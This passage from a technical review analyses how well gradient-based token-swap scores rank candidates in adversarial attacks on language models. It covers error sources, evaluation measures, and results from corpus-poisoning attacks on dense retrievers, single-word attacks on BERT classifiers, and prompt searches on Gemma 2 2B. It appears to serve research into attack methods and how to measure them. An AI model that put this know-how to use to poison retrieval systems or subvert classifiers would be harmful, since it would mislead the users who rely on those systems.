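The gradient can therefore depend on behaviour that can't be observed in any real text. Let $\phi(t)$ be the loss along the line from "good" to "terrific", and suppose we add $5t(1 - t)$ to it. The added term is zero at both ends, so the losses of both texts and the exact difference between them stay the same. But the slope at "good" rises by 5, which raises the score. A similar construction works for the whole vocabulary, because the tokens are a finite set of separate points, so knowing the loss for every possible text would not be enough to determine the gradient.

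The score is misleading when the slope at the current token holds only close to that token. If the loss behaves oddly halfway along the line to the new token, that alone doesn't make the score wrong, because the exact change in loss depends only on the two ends.

Grathwohl and colleagues note that many continuous functions may agree on the same discrete data. Under their theorem, the preferable one is the function whose gradient changes most slowly. But someone attacking an existing language model usually uses the function that the model's architecture provides.

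Irregular behaviour between tokens may cause many of the ranking errors in trained models, but this is a conjecture. In work on BERT that Thompson and colleagues cite, rounding to the nearest token caused a loss of activation. This gives the conjecture some indirect support, because it means that a model's response can change considerably between a token and a point that corresponds to no text.

### Normalisation and long embeddings

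Transformers contain normalisation layers, which rescale vectors to a standard size, so tripling the length of a layer's input vector makes almost no difference to its output. BERT applies one of these layers to the summed embeddings before its first block.

Kramár and colleagues work out the resulting error for a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. If the current vector is $(1, 0)$, making it slightly longer doesn't change the output, but moving it slightly sideways does. The first-order estimate of the output for a new vector $(x, y)$ is therefore $(1, y)$, whereas the exact output is $(x, y)/\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$.

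| New vector | Estimated output | Exact output | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.98, 0.17)$, a turn of 10 degrees | $(1, 0.17)$ | $(0.98, 0.17)$ | 0.02 |
| $(0, 1)$, a turn of 90 degrees | $(1, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | 1 |
| $(0, 3)$, the same turn and three times the length | $(1, 3)$ | $(0, 1)$ | 2.24 |

The exact output always has length 1, so an error of 1 is as large as the output. The last two vectors have the same effect on the model, but the estimated sideways movement is three times as large for the longer one.

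Kramár and colleagues prove this error only for the toy model. Nanda suggests that normalisation contributes to the bad estimates for the residual stream, but doesn't test its effect separately. One proposed remedy treats the divisor as a constant when calculating the gradient. In the toy model, this removes the error if both vectors have the same length, but often increases it for small changes. Kramár and colleagues expect the remedy to help with the residual stream, but leave testing this to later work.

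Normalisation also makes tokens with long embeddings likely to get exaggerated scores. The score is the length of $\delta$ times the length of $g_i$ times the cosine of the angle between them. So among tokens whose directions are unrelated to the gradient, those furthest from the current token tend to have the most extreme scores, and a token with a very long embedding is far from most others.

Even a small group of distant tokens could dominate the top of the ranking. Suppose that 1% of BERT's vocabulary, about 305 tokens, lies twice as far from the current token as the rest, and that scores follow a Gaussian distribution around zero with a standard deviation proportional to distance. If the standard deviation is 1 for the ordinary tokens and 2 for the distant ones, about seven distant tokens and one ordinary token would score above 4 on average.

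Under the formula, greater distance inflates the scores. Long embeddings may crowd the top of the ranking in real models, but this is a conjecture. Embedding lengths do vary within a vocabulary. For example, Wu and colleagues mention that tokens which make models behave erratically often have unusually short embeddings.

### Saturated attention

An attention step compares a query vector at one position with a key vector at each position it can draw on. A function called softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight $w$ follows an S-shaped curve:

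$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $z$ measures how well that key matches the query compared with the others. The slope of the curve is $w(1 - w)$, which is close to zero when the weight is near 0 or 1. Attention is said to be saturated in these flat regions.

Suppose the current token has $z = -6$ and so receives a weight of 0.0025. A replacement would raise $z$ to 3 and receive a weight of 0.95. The slope at the current token is also about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the increase is 9 × 0.0025, or about 0.02. The actual increase is 0.95, which is 43 times as large.

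A token's contribution to the attention step's output is its weight multiplied by its value vector. When the weight is 0.0025, the gradient with respect to the value is also very small. The score can therefore miss a token that would both attract attention and contribute something important, because changing only the weight or only the value has little effect.

The estimate can also be too large. If the current token has $z = 0$, the slope is 0.25, so the predicted rise in weight for an increase of 9 in $z$ is 2.25. The weight starts at 0.5 and can't exceed 1, so the actual rise is just under 0.5.

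Kramár and colleagues measured the effect of saturation in Pythia-12B. They used a text that gave Barcelona as the city and asked for the country, and took replacement values from a similar text about Beijing and China. Many queries and keys were false negatives, with large exact effects but low estimated ranks, and many of these could cause a large change in attention. The researchers then calculated the change in the softmax exactly and used the gradient only for the rest of the model. This correction removed many of the false negatives, and applying it to all the queries and keys took less computation than two forward passes.

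There is direct evidence that saturation hides important changes to queries and keys inside the model. A token swap passes through the same kind of softmax, so saturation can affect it too. Kramár and colleagues did not test token swaps, though, so we can only guess how many good ones saturation hides.

### Effects that cancel

A change inside a transformer can affect the output directly, or indirectly by altering what later layers do. If the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in one causes a large relative error in the total. Suppose the direct effect raises the loss by 10 and the indirect effect lowers it by 9, for a total of +1. If the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9, or +0.1. An overestimate of 12% gives the total the wrong sign.

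Researchers have also found that gradients through skip connections, which carry a vector past a layer unchanged, often oppose the gradients through the bypassed layers.

To reduce the problem, Kramár and colleagues blocked the gradient through one layer at a time, recalculated the estimates each time, and averaged their absolute values. Blocking a layer breaks up cancellations that depend on that layer. On the same Barcelona text, this greatly improved the estimates for three neurons that ordinary attribution patching had ranked much too low.

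They checked whether cancellation explained these cases by dividing each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. The median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. Two of the three neurons had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, so their direct effects were much larger than what remained after the indirect effects. The third had no direct effect, so this check provides no evidence of cancellation there.

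These measurements support cancellation as a cause of error for neurons, but applying that explanation to token swaps is again a conjecture. Other errors remain unexplained. On a task like Nanda's, Kramár and colleagues found that the corrected estimates were notably worse when they reversed the direction of the replacement, and they have no satisfactory explanation for this.

### Several swaps from one gradient

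Some attacks apply several swaps after a single backward pass, as Ebrahimi and colleagues did for adversarial training. Adding up the scores then leaves out any interaction between the swaps. For changes $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ at two positions, the second-order part of the error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_j^\top H_{jj}\delta_j + \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\delta_j$$

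where $H_{ii}$ and $H_{jj}$ describe the curvature at each position separately. The last term is the interaction, and $H_{ij}$ describes how a change at one position alters the slope at the other. It can be large even if both scores are accurate for the swaps on their own. In a review that calls a film "very good", changing "very" to "not" makes the phrase negative, and so does changing "good" to "bad". Making both changes produces "not bad", which is mildly positive.

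In the Ising model, the gradient predicts the effect of any single change exactly, so the error comes only from interactions between changes. If two variables are linked with strength 0.1, switching both on makes the log-probability 0.2 higher than the sum of the two estimates predicts.

Interactions can therefore cause errors. The size of these errors in practice depends on the model and on which positions change. Grathwohl and colleagues expect the estimate to become less accurate as a sampler changes more variables at once. Even so, choosing three or five changes from the same gradient made their sampler converge faster in one experiment. Their method checks the combined change exactly before accepting it, which limits the effect of a bad estimate.

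Interactions between swaps don't affect an attack that makes one swap and then calculates a new gradient.

### Choosing the highest of many scores

Even if the errors were zero on average, the top-ranked swap's score would usually overestimate its benefit. A swap can rank first because it is good or because its error is favourable, and tens of thousands of candidates give many chances for a large favourable error.

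A simple model shows how strong this selection effect can be. Let $T$ be the exact reduction in the loss from a swap and $S$ the reduction that its score predicts. Assume that $S = T + \varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ is independent of $T$, and that both follow Gaussian distributions with a mean of zero. If the correlation between $S$ and $T$ is $\rho$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S] = \rho^2 S$$

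If the correlation is 0.3, a value assumed here for illustration, the expected gain is 9% of the predicted gain, compared with 81% at a correlation of 0.9.

For the 30,521 possible replacements at one position in BERT, take the standard deviation of the exact reductions as the unit. If the candidates are independent, the average results are:

| Quantity | Reduction in the loss |
|---|---|
| Predicted for the top-ranked swap | 13.7 |
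| Expected from the top-ranked swap | 1.2 |
| Expected from the truly best swap | 4.1 |

A swap with the expected gain of 1.2 would beat about 89% of the tokens in the vocabulary, so using the ranking is much better than choosing at random. But nearly all of the predicted gain of 13.7 is error, and the top-ranked swap would raise the loss about one time in ten.

Under this model, the exact order near the top also matters little. The expected gain is 1.2 for the swap ranked first and 0.55 for the swap ranked 1,000th. That difference of 0.65 is smaller than the standard deviation of individual results around these averages, which is 0.95. This agrees with *ADAPT*, which found that improvements were spread almost evenly across the gradient ranks of the shortlisted swaps.

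The 9% figure depends heavily on assuming that the errors are independent of the exact changes. Saturated attention, for instance, shrinks the scores of some of the most effective swaps, which makes the error depend on the exact change. If scores and exact changes had the same spread and a correlation of 0.3, the expected gain would be 30% of the prediction instead of 9%.

In the model, every candidate also has the same error distribution, but the possible error actually grows with distance. The highest scores may therefore come disproportionately from the swaps with the least reliable estimates, which would make the selection effect stronger than the model predicts. On the other hand, tokens with similar embeddings tend to have similar errors, so there are fewer independent chances of an extreme error.

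Exact reductions are also unlikely to average zero. After a search has made many good swaps, most further swaps probably raise the loss, and the top-ranked swap would then raise it more than one time in ten. The reductions may not follow a Gaussian distribution either. If a few swaps have far larger effects than the rest and the gradient detects them, the highest scores will be more reliable than the model predicts.

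## What it means for a top-ranked swap to fail

Saying that the gradient picks the wrong token can mean several things. The top-ranked swap may not be the best one, or it may move the loss the wrong way. The best swap may be missing from the shortlist. The whole ranking may correlate poorly with the exact loss changes. Any of these can happen without some of the others, and how much each matters depends on the attacker. A bad first choice hurts an attacker who makes the top-ranked swap without checking it, but an attacker who tests a shortlist of 100 wastes only one forward pass on it.

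### Measures and chance levels

Top-1 agreement is how often the swap with the best first-order score is also the best by exact loss change. Each position gives only a yes or no, so measuring agreement requires averaging over many positions and texts. A top-ranked swap that isn't the best counts as a failure, even if it lowers the loss by 0.99 and the best swap lowers it by 1.

The improvement rate is the share of evaluated swaps that move the loss in the wanted direction. It counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one.

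Recall at $k$ is how often the truly best swap is among the $k$ swaps with the best scores. It is easily confused with how often the top-ranked swap is among the $k$ truly best. Su and colleagues write that the gradient "guesses within the top ten tokens 58% of the time", which could mean either. An attacker needs recall at 10 to know how often testing the ten top-ranked candidates would find the best swap.

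A shortlist without the best swap may still contain one that is nearly as good. *ZAPS* (2026) measures a similar shortfall in neural architecture search, which looks for accurate network designs without training every one. It reports regret, the relative gap in accuracy between the best design overall and the best one that a method evaluated. For token swaps, the equivalent is the share of the best possible gain that the shortlist misses.

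Rank correlation compares the whole ranking with the exact one. Spearman's version for $n$ candidates without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_v^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_v$ is the difference between candidate $v$'s two ranks. Kendall's version, $\tau$, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Both run from $-1$ to 1.

The last measure is the share of the total gain that comes from the $k$ highest ranks. For an attacker lowering the loss, it is

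$$\frac{\sum_{v \in \text{top } k} \max(0, -\Delta L(i,v))}{\sum_{\text{all } v} \max(0, -\Delta L(i,v))}$$

A rank's share of the total gain can differ sharply from its improvement rate. In *ADAPT*, the highest ranks contributed a disproportionate share of the total gain, even though improvements were spread nearly evenly across ranks.

In the four-candidate example, the gradient ranks the swaps in the order $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$, but the exact order is $d$, $b$, $c$, $a$. The table compares each measure with its average under a random ranking.

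| Measure | Four-candidate example | Chance in the example | Chance at one position in BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 agreement | 0 | 25% | 1 in 30,521 |
| Improvement rate among swaps with negative scores | 67% | 75% | the share of all swaps that improve the loss |
| Recall at $k$, with $k = 2$ in the example | 0 | 50% | $k$ in 30,521 |
| Spearman's correlation | $-0.8$ | 0 | 0 |
| Share of gain from the top $k$, with $k = 2$ in the example | 31% | 50% | $k$ in 30,521 |

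Two of the three swaps with negative scores lower the loss, a smaller proportion than the three of four among all candidates. The two highest-ranked swaps account for 2.5 of a total gain of 8. A shortlist of two would miss $d$ but include $b$, which achieves 2.5 of the best possible reduction of 4, so the regret is 37.5%. Four candidates are too few to prove much, because a random ranking of four would have a Spearman correlation of $-0.8$ or lower one time in six.

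With a full vocabulary, a low agreement rate can be far above chance. If the model has BERT's vocabulary, Su and colleagues' top-1 agreement of 9% is about 2,700 times the chance level, although the top-ranked swap is still wrong 91% of the time. The chance level falls to 1 in 915,630 if the ranking covers swaps at all 30 positions of a passage.

### When the measures disagree

Two invented cases show how little the correlation can reveal about a shortlist. Both involve the 30,521 replacements at one position in BERT.

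In the first case, only 100 swaps lower the loss. The gradient gives them the 100 best scores, but it orders the swaps at random both within that group and among the rest. In the second case, 100 tokens with very long embeddings get the best scores but raise the loss more than any other token would. The gradient ranks all the other tokens in the correct order.

| Measure | Useful swaps on top, order random | Harmful swaps on top, rest perfect |
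|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Top-1 agreement | 1% | 0 |
| Recall at 100 | 100% | 0 |
| Improvement rate in the top 100 | 100% | 0 |

The correlation gives every candidate equal weight, so it depends almost entirely on the order of the 30,421 swaps outside the shortlist. An attacker who tests 100 candidates never uses that order.

Attribution patching provides less extreme examples from real models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared estimated and exact effects for connections between a model's components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects, yet attribution patching was better than a slower method at finding the connections that mattered. The estimates were also about twice as large as the exact effects. An error like that doesn't harm a ranking, because halving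 every score leaves the order unchanged.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) ranked attention heads by their estimated effects. Across several models and tasks, Kendall's $\tau$ ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, which means the estimates put about 68% to 86% of pairs in the right order. On a name-prediction task with GPT-2, the 20 highest-ranked heads included 95% of the true top 20. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, so a random selection of 20 would include about 14%. But the head with the 7th-largest exact effect was ranked 27th, because its estimate was less than a quarter of that effect.

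Errors can also be concentrated in a few items, as in the second invented case. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the estimates' error on GPT-2. That result doesn't imply a similar figure for token swaps, but a test should record which tokens cause the largest errors as well as the average error.

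Drug researchers face the same choice of measures in virtual screening, where a program ranks chemical compounds and a laboratory tests only those at the top. *Estimation of the applicability domain of kernel-based machine learning models* calls this the early recognition problem. A common measure is the enrichment factor, which is the proportion of compounds near the top of the list that are active, divided by the proportion in the whole list. A random selection scores 1, as *Advancements in Ligand-Based Virtual Screening* notes. The equivalent for token swaps is the shortlist's improvement rate divided by the improvement rate over the whole vocabulary.

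*Structure-Based Virtual Screening* cites an argument that a standard whole-list measure is sufficient because it correlates with one that gives more weight to the top. That may hold when a ranking is about equally reliable throughout, but there is reason to doubt it for token swaps, where the highest scores may be the least reliable.

### Looking only inside the shortlist

Many experiments evaluate only the swaps that the gradient selected. These swaps have similar gradient scores, so random differences between them matter more and the correlation between the scores and the swaps' actual effects falls, which is called range restriction.

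In the Gaussian model from the discussion of selection effects, if scores and exact changes have a correlation of 0.3 over BERT's vocabulary, the correlation falls to about 0.11 within the 1,024 highest-scoring swaps. A correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.59. The shortlist may still be useful, because even with an overall correlation of 0.3 it would contain the best swap about a quarter of the time, roughly eight times as often as a random shortlist of the same size.

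The nearly even spread of improvements in *ADAPT* needs the same caution, because the candidates came from the 1,024 highest-ranked tokens. The result describes the order within that group and can't show whether the group is better than the rest of the vocabulary. To test that, the researchers also drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary.

Selecting by the exact result restricts the range too. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023) calculates correlations both for all network designs and for the most accurate 5%, because the good designs matter most. If the correlation is low among the top 5%, the estimates can't order those designs well, but they may still separate them easily from the other 95%.

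Testing only the shortlist also misses any good swaps outside it. For attribution patching, Kramár and colleagues check for missed effects by replacing random subsets of the unselected components together. From the results, they calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect they could have missed. This is efficient because one forward pass tests many components. The method doesn't apply directly to swaps at one position, because a position can hold only one token at a time.

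An attacker can instead test a random sample of the unselected swaps one by one. If none of 300 sampled swaps beats the best one on the shortlist, the attacker can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unselected swaps would. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so about 300 better swaps could remain. To have a 95% chance of testing the best swap, the attacker would have to sample 95% of the vocabulary.

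### Baselines and stages of the search

An improvement rate of 30% for top-ranked swaps is excellent if 2% of all swaps improve the loss and poor if 40% do. This chance level can't be calculated in advance, so researchers have to estimate it by testing random swaps at the same positions in the same texts.

A fair baseline also gets the same number of forward passes. Kramár and colleagues count how many components they must test, in order of estimated effect, to find the $K$ with the largest effects. They compare this count with those for a random order and a perfect ranking, which needs only $K$ tests. In the four-candidate example, finding $d$ takes four tests in gradient order, an average of 2.5 in random order, and one with a perfect ranking.

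The chance level is likely to drop during a search, as fewer improving swaps remain. The improvement rate can therefore fall even if the gradient ranks swaps as well as before. Comparing the rate with the chance level at each stage separates the effect of having fewer improving swaps from the effect of worse ranking.

How an experiment samples texts from a search can introduce another bias. When no shortlisted swap lowers the loss, the text stays the same and the search tries again. An experiment that samples steps at random will therefore count many times the texts on which the shortlist failed. Counting each distinct text once removes the repetition. Texts from a search that doesn't use gradients provide a further check, because they don't depend on the gradient's past successes and failures.

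### Noise in the exact evaluation

Some losses, such as the loss for a trigger that should work on any film review, are averages over many examples. Calculating how much a swap changes the loss on a small batch gives an exact result for that batch but only an estimate for all reviews.

This matters when the batch is supposed to represent a larger set. If the exact changes vary between swaps with a standard deviation of $\sigma_T$, and each swap's change varies between examples with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a batch of $n$ examples limits the correlation that even a perfect score can reach to

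$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma^2/n}}$$

assuming that the sampling errors are independent across swaps. With $\sigma_T = 0.05$, $\sigma = 0.4$ and 16 examples, the limit is 0.45. With 1,600 examples it is 0.98. Top-1 agreement suffers as well, because the swap that looks best on a small batch may owe its place to luck.

Using the same batch for the gradient and the exact test isolates the linearisation error, because both are then based on the same loss. Testing on a separate batch shows how well the chosen swap works on new examples, but it combines linearisation error with sampling error. Researchers should report whether they measured linearisation error alone or both together.

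Zhang and Wang found that about 10 to 15 prompts were enough to get stable estimates of how much a correction reduced the error. But those estimates are averages over components, and identifying the best of 30,521 swaps, many of them nearly equal, may need far more examples.

Low numerical precision also adds noise. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that represents values between 4 and 8 in steps of about 0.03. If the program stores a loss near 6 in this format, two swaps whose losses differ by 0.01 may appear equal. Calculating the final loss in 32-bit numbers removes this rounding, but rounding in earlier layers can still reverse the order of two swaps with similar losses.

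Repeating the exact evaluation on a second batch, or at higher precision, shows how noisy it is. If two exact evaluations agree on the best swap only 60% of the time, some of the gradient's top-1 disagreement with the exact evaluation is due to this noise.

### Designing a sound test

A sound test would compute the exact loss change for every token in the vocabulary at a sample of positions. It would save these values and every first-order score, so that other researchers could calculate any measure from the same data. Architecture search already has data of this kind. *ZAPS* uses a collection of 15,625 network designs with known accuracies, and separately reports a method's regret, a rank correlation, and the share of the true top 100 designs that the method evaluated.

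At the earlier assumed speed of 1,000 passes a second, testing BERT's full vocabulary at 200 positions would take about 1.7 hours. If top-1 agreement were 9%, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way. The positions should come from many texts, because results within one text are likely to be similar, which would make the calculated margin too small.

The sample should include texts from the start, middle and end of several searches, with random swaps as a baseline at each stage. It should also cover more than one model and more than one loss, such as a classifier's log-loss and a search encoder's similarity, because Zhang and Wang found that correlations varied widely across models and tasks.

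The texts should include some on which the method isn't expected to do well. Kramár and colleagues chose most of their text pairs to isolate a simple behaviour, then added a pair of unrelated passages as a harder case. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on that pair.

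## What happens when top-ranked swaps are evaluated

Researchers have compared first-order scores with exact results on search encoders, text classifiers and features inside a small language model. Ranking by gradient often misses the best swap, but it produces much better shortlists than random selection.

### Search encoders

Su and colleagues compared the true rank of replacement tokens with their rank by first-order score. The top-scoring token was the best replacement 9% of the time. The best replacement was among the ten top-scoring tokens 58% of the time, if their wording means recall at 10. The caption with these figures doesn't include the number of positions tested or the name of the encoder, so readers can't calculate a margin of error or tell which model the figures describe.

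On that reading, the best token is ranked second to tenth in 49% of cases, an average of about 5.4% per rank, so the top-ranked token is less than twice as likely to be the best as an average token from the next nine. In 42% of cases, the best token is outside the top ten.

Another experiment compared complete searches that chose candidates by gradient with searches that chose them at random. Both versions picked a random position, tested a set of candidates exactly, and kept the best one if it improved the passage. The gradient version tested the candidates with the highest scores, while the random version drew them uniformly from the vocabulary. On Natural Questions, a collection of Google search queries, the random version had to test 900 candidates per step for its planted passage to beat the correct passage for a query as often as the gradient version's did with 30.

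Su and colleagues conclude that the random version is 30 times slower. Each step's gradient takes about as much compute as two or three forward passes, which lowers the ratio to about 27.

In a further comparison, both versions attacked five encoders with 150 candidates per step. The table gives the percentage of test queries for which a single planted passage appeared in the first 20 results, averaged over four runs. MS MARCO is a second collection of queries, with passages from the web.

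| Encoder | Natural Questions, gradient | Natural Questions, random | MS MARCO, gradient | MS MARCO, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 91.1 | 80.2 | 83.7 | 66.9 |
| Contriever-MS (Contriever with extra training on MS MARCO) | 58.4 | 32.5 | 22.7 | 14.0 |
| ANCE | 65.7 | 31.0 | 76.2 | 49.4 |
| DPR, trained on several collections | 5.4 | 3.7 | 9.9 | 6.4 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 2.0 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

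The gradient version did better in all ten comparisons, but not every gap is convincing. For Contriever-MS on MS MARCO, the gap was only 8.7 points, while the standard deviations across runs were 12.0 and 13.5 points. The advantage also depends on what counts as success. For ANCE on Natural Questions, the gradient version got its passage into first place for 8.7% of queries and the random version for 1.9%. For a place in the top 100, the figures were 94.9% and 71.6%.

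Success rates are also indirect evidence about ranking, because they depend on the encoder. Both versions mostly failed against DPR, possibly because few 30-token passages resemble many queries at once in DPR's vector space. If so, even a perfect ranking would not help much.

Different runs of the same attack can also give different results. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran Zhong and colleagues' published code. With one planted passage against Contriever-MS on Natural Questions, they measured a success rate of 48.4%, while the original paper reported 0.5%. They suspect a typing error in the original.

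These results come from earlier work on small encoders. Su and colleagues published their study in 2024, and the five encoders date from 2020 to 2022. According to Li and colleagues, all five are the size of BERT-base.

### Classifiers with every swap tested

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, tested every possible single-token swap on two BERT classifiers, one for news topics and one for film reviews. For each correctly labelled sentence, they checked whether placing a given token at any position would change the label. An average news item has 43 words and the vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so one item requires about 1.3 million forward passes. Testing one news item took 720 seconds on a single graphics processor. The whole news set took 197 hours, and the film reviews took 115 hours.

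Successful swaps were common. On average, 9.1% of the vocabulary (about 2,700 tokens) could change the label of a news item, and 16.2% (about 4,900 tokens) could change the label of a film review. The most effective 0.1% of the vocabulary could each change the label of at least 38.7% of the news items and 49.4% of the reviews.

These counts include every label change, even if the swap made the sentence meaningless or actually changed its topic or sentiment. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a review would count. The attack that Xu and colleagues later built on these results also requires the new sentence to be fluent and similar to the original, which leaves far fewer swaps.

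The next experiment measured how much of the exhaustive result a gradient-ordered search could recover. The search sorts all the swaps for a sentence by the predicted probability of the correct label, lowest first, tests them in that order, and stops after a fixed number of failures in a row. A second phase tries tokens that have already changed the label of many other sentences in the same class and places each one at the position with the best score.

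| Classifier | Sentence-token pairs that change the label, exhaustive test | Pairs found by the gradient-ordered search | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 9.1% | 8.5% | 93% |
| Film reviews | 16.2% | 13.6% | 84% |

The last column assumes that both tests used the same sentences. The gradient-ordered search used 1,000 sentences sampled from the training data, and the running times imply that the exhaustive test also covered about 1,000.

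The recovered share differs from recall at $k$ because it counts all successful tokens, not only the best one, and because the number of tests varies from sentence to sentence. The second phase also uses results from other sentences, so not everything the search found is due to the gradient. The comparison did not include a random order. Even so, this is some of the strongest evidence that first-order scores can find most of the useful swaps in a text, because the results were checked against an exhaustive test.

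The experiment also shows that the starting point of the linear estimate matters. Xu and colleagues don't take the gradient at the original word. They first replace that word with BERT's mask token, a placeholder that BERT learned to fill in during its training, and score each candidate by

$$(e_v - e_{\text{mask}})^\top g_{\text{mask}}$$

where $e_{\text{mask}}$ is the embedding of the mask token and $g_{\text{mask}}$ is the gradient with the mask in place. This takes a forward and a backward pass for every position, where the usual method needs only one of each for the whole sentence. Despite the extra cost, it came closer to the exhaustive result in the same amount of time than a version that took the gradient at the original word.

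Both versions score the same swaps on the same classifier, so the slope at the original word must be worse for ranking them than the slope at the mask. Saturation could explain this, because if the classifier is very confident about the original sentence, the log-probability of the correct label is nearly flat there, and removing a word may move the input to a point where the slope is more informative. Another possible explanation is that the mask's embedding is closer than the original word's to those of most candidates. Xu and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

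### Features inside Gemma 2 2B

In *ADAPT*, a 2026 preprint, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins searched for short prompts that strongly activate features of Gemma 2 2B, an open language model that Google released in 2024. The features come from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to represent a model's internal vectors using only a few features at a time from a large set.

The researchers chose 50 features of varying difficulty. For each one, they had already run a gradient-guided search on six prompts at once, and they now replayed the most and least successful of the six. At each step, they generated 128 new candidates:

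- 64 used tokens drawn at random from the 1,024 with the best first-order scores.
- 64 used tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, limited to the most likely tokens that together had a probability of 95%.

The researchers computed the exact activation for every candidate and recorded the gradient rank of those that improved on the current prompt. The original searches ran for 50 rounds, and if the researchers replayed all of them, each of the two methods produced about 320,000 candidates.

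Among the 1,024 tokens shortlisted by gradient, those near the bottom were almost as likely to improve the activation as those near the top, but the highest-ranked tokens contributed a disproportionate share of the total gain. The researchers conclude that the estimate is noisy but occasionally ranks exceptionally good candidates near the top.

A gradient shortlist misses some useful swaps. When candidates came from the model's own predictions, many of the tokens that improved the activation had high gradient ranks, but many others had middling ranks, and a second cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting, ranked at the very bottom.

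The size of that bottom cluster is hard to interpret, however, because language models often predict punctuation. This method therefore proposes many punctuation tokens, and some will improve the activation by chance. To find out whether the gradient scores punctuation less accurately than other tokens, researchers would also need the ranks of the punctuation tokens that didn't improve the activation. But the gradient clearly underestimated any bottom-ranked token that improves the activation, however often the model proposes it.

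In a third test, the researchers drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary. Tokens with better gradient ranks produced more of the improvements. Because neither the gradient nor the model's predictions had filtered the tokens, this is the study's best evidence that the top of the ranking contains more useful swaps than the rest.

They also compared complete searches on a larger set of 486 features. The gradient-guided search reached a higher activation than a gradient-free beam search on 56.4% of them. It did better on features in the early layers, while the beam search was slightly ahead in the last layers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient, because the beam search also differs in how it builds a prompt: it adds likely tokens to the end and keeps 128 partial prompts at a time. Still, it shows that a search can do nearly as well without first-order scores.

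The rank experiments cover one small model and one kind of loss. The replayed prompts came from gradient-guided searches, so the gradient had already influenced the prompts used to test it.

### How a flat ranking can beat random choice

In Gemma 2 2B, a token's rank within the shortlist is a weak predictor of whether it will improve the loss. In the search encoders, 30 gradient-chosen candidates do as well as 900 random ones. These findings are compatible because the first compares tokens within a shortlist, while the second compares a shortlist with the whole vocabulary.

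Suppose that about 610 of the 30,521 possible replacements at one position in BERT (2%) lower the loss. Suppose also that each of the 1,024 highest-ranked tokens has a 20% chance of lowering it, regardless of its rank. Rank within this shortlist then doesn't predict which tokens lower the loss, but a shortlisted token is still ten times as likely to do so as a random one. The shortlist contains about 205 of the 610 useful tokens, and the other two-thirds rank too low to be included.

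A flat shortlist of 1,024 tokens covers about a thirtieth of BERT's vocabulary, so it can explain a thirtyfold advantage only if it contains nearly every useful swap. But the search needs only one good swap at each step, and the size of the improvement matters as well as the number of swaps that improve the loss. If the largest gains are concentrated at the top, as they were in Gemma 2 2B, the 30 highest-ranked tokens can lower the loss much more than 30 tokens from further down the list.

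The Gaussian model from the discussion of selection effects can approximately reproduce both patterns. With a correlation of about 0.4 between scores and exact changes over BERT's vocabulary, the best of the 30 highest-ranked swaps is, on average, as good as the best of 900 random ones. Within the top 1,024, the correlation is only about 0.15. If a fifth of all swaps lowered the loss, about 61% of those in the top quarter of the shortlist would lower it, compared with 46% in the bottom quarter. If only 2% of all swaps lowered the loss, the figures would be 15% and 8%, a proportionally steeper decline. An almost flat distribution is therefore easier to explain when improvements are common.

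The papers establish these results separately, and the connection between them is an inference, since the models, losses and vocabularies differ. To confirm it, researchers would have to use the same model to measure both the ranks within the shortlist and the number of random candidates needed to match the shortlist.

The results on search encoders also raise a puzzle. If the ten tokens ranked highest by gradient include the best one 58% of the time, a random set would need about 17,700 of BERT's 30,521 replacements to have the same chance. Su and colleagues may instead mean that the top-ranked token is among the ten truly best 58% of the time. A random set would then need about 2,540 candidates to have the same chance of including one of those ten. Under either reading, the gradient's advantage at a single position is far greater than thirtyfold.

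This is probably partly because a search can succeed without the best swap. The best of 900 random tokens ranks about 34th in the whole vocabulary on average. If the 34th-best swap lowers the loss almost as much as the best one, finding the best one adds little, and a later step may make up the difference. The percentages may also come from an encoder, or a stage of the search, where the gradient ranks tokens unusually well. The available data can't separate these explanations.

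Attackers can better estimate how much compute they need from the comparison of complete searches. The percentages for individual swaps are a more direct test of the linear approximation, because they don't include later steps that could hide an error in the ranking.

### Indirect evidence on distance

The bound on the linearisation error grows with the distance between two embeddings, so a ranking of nearby tokens should be more accurate. Wu and colleagues tested a search based on this idea on ten open language models. They were looking for glitch tokens, which make a model behave erratically and often leave it very uncertain about the next token. Their search therefore uses first-order scores to predict which tokens would make the model most uncertain.

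At each step, the search considers only the 32 tokens closest to the current one and tests the eight with the best scores. Of the first 1,000 tokens it tested, an average of 612 were glitch tokens. A rival method that looks for unusual embeddings found 554. The search generally found fewer glitch tokens when Wu and colleagues widened the neighbourhood, and considerably fewer when they removed the limit. They attribute this to the linear estimate becoming less accurate over longer distances.

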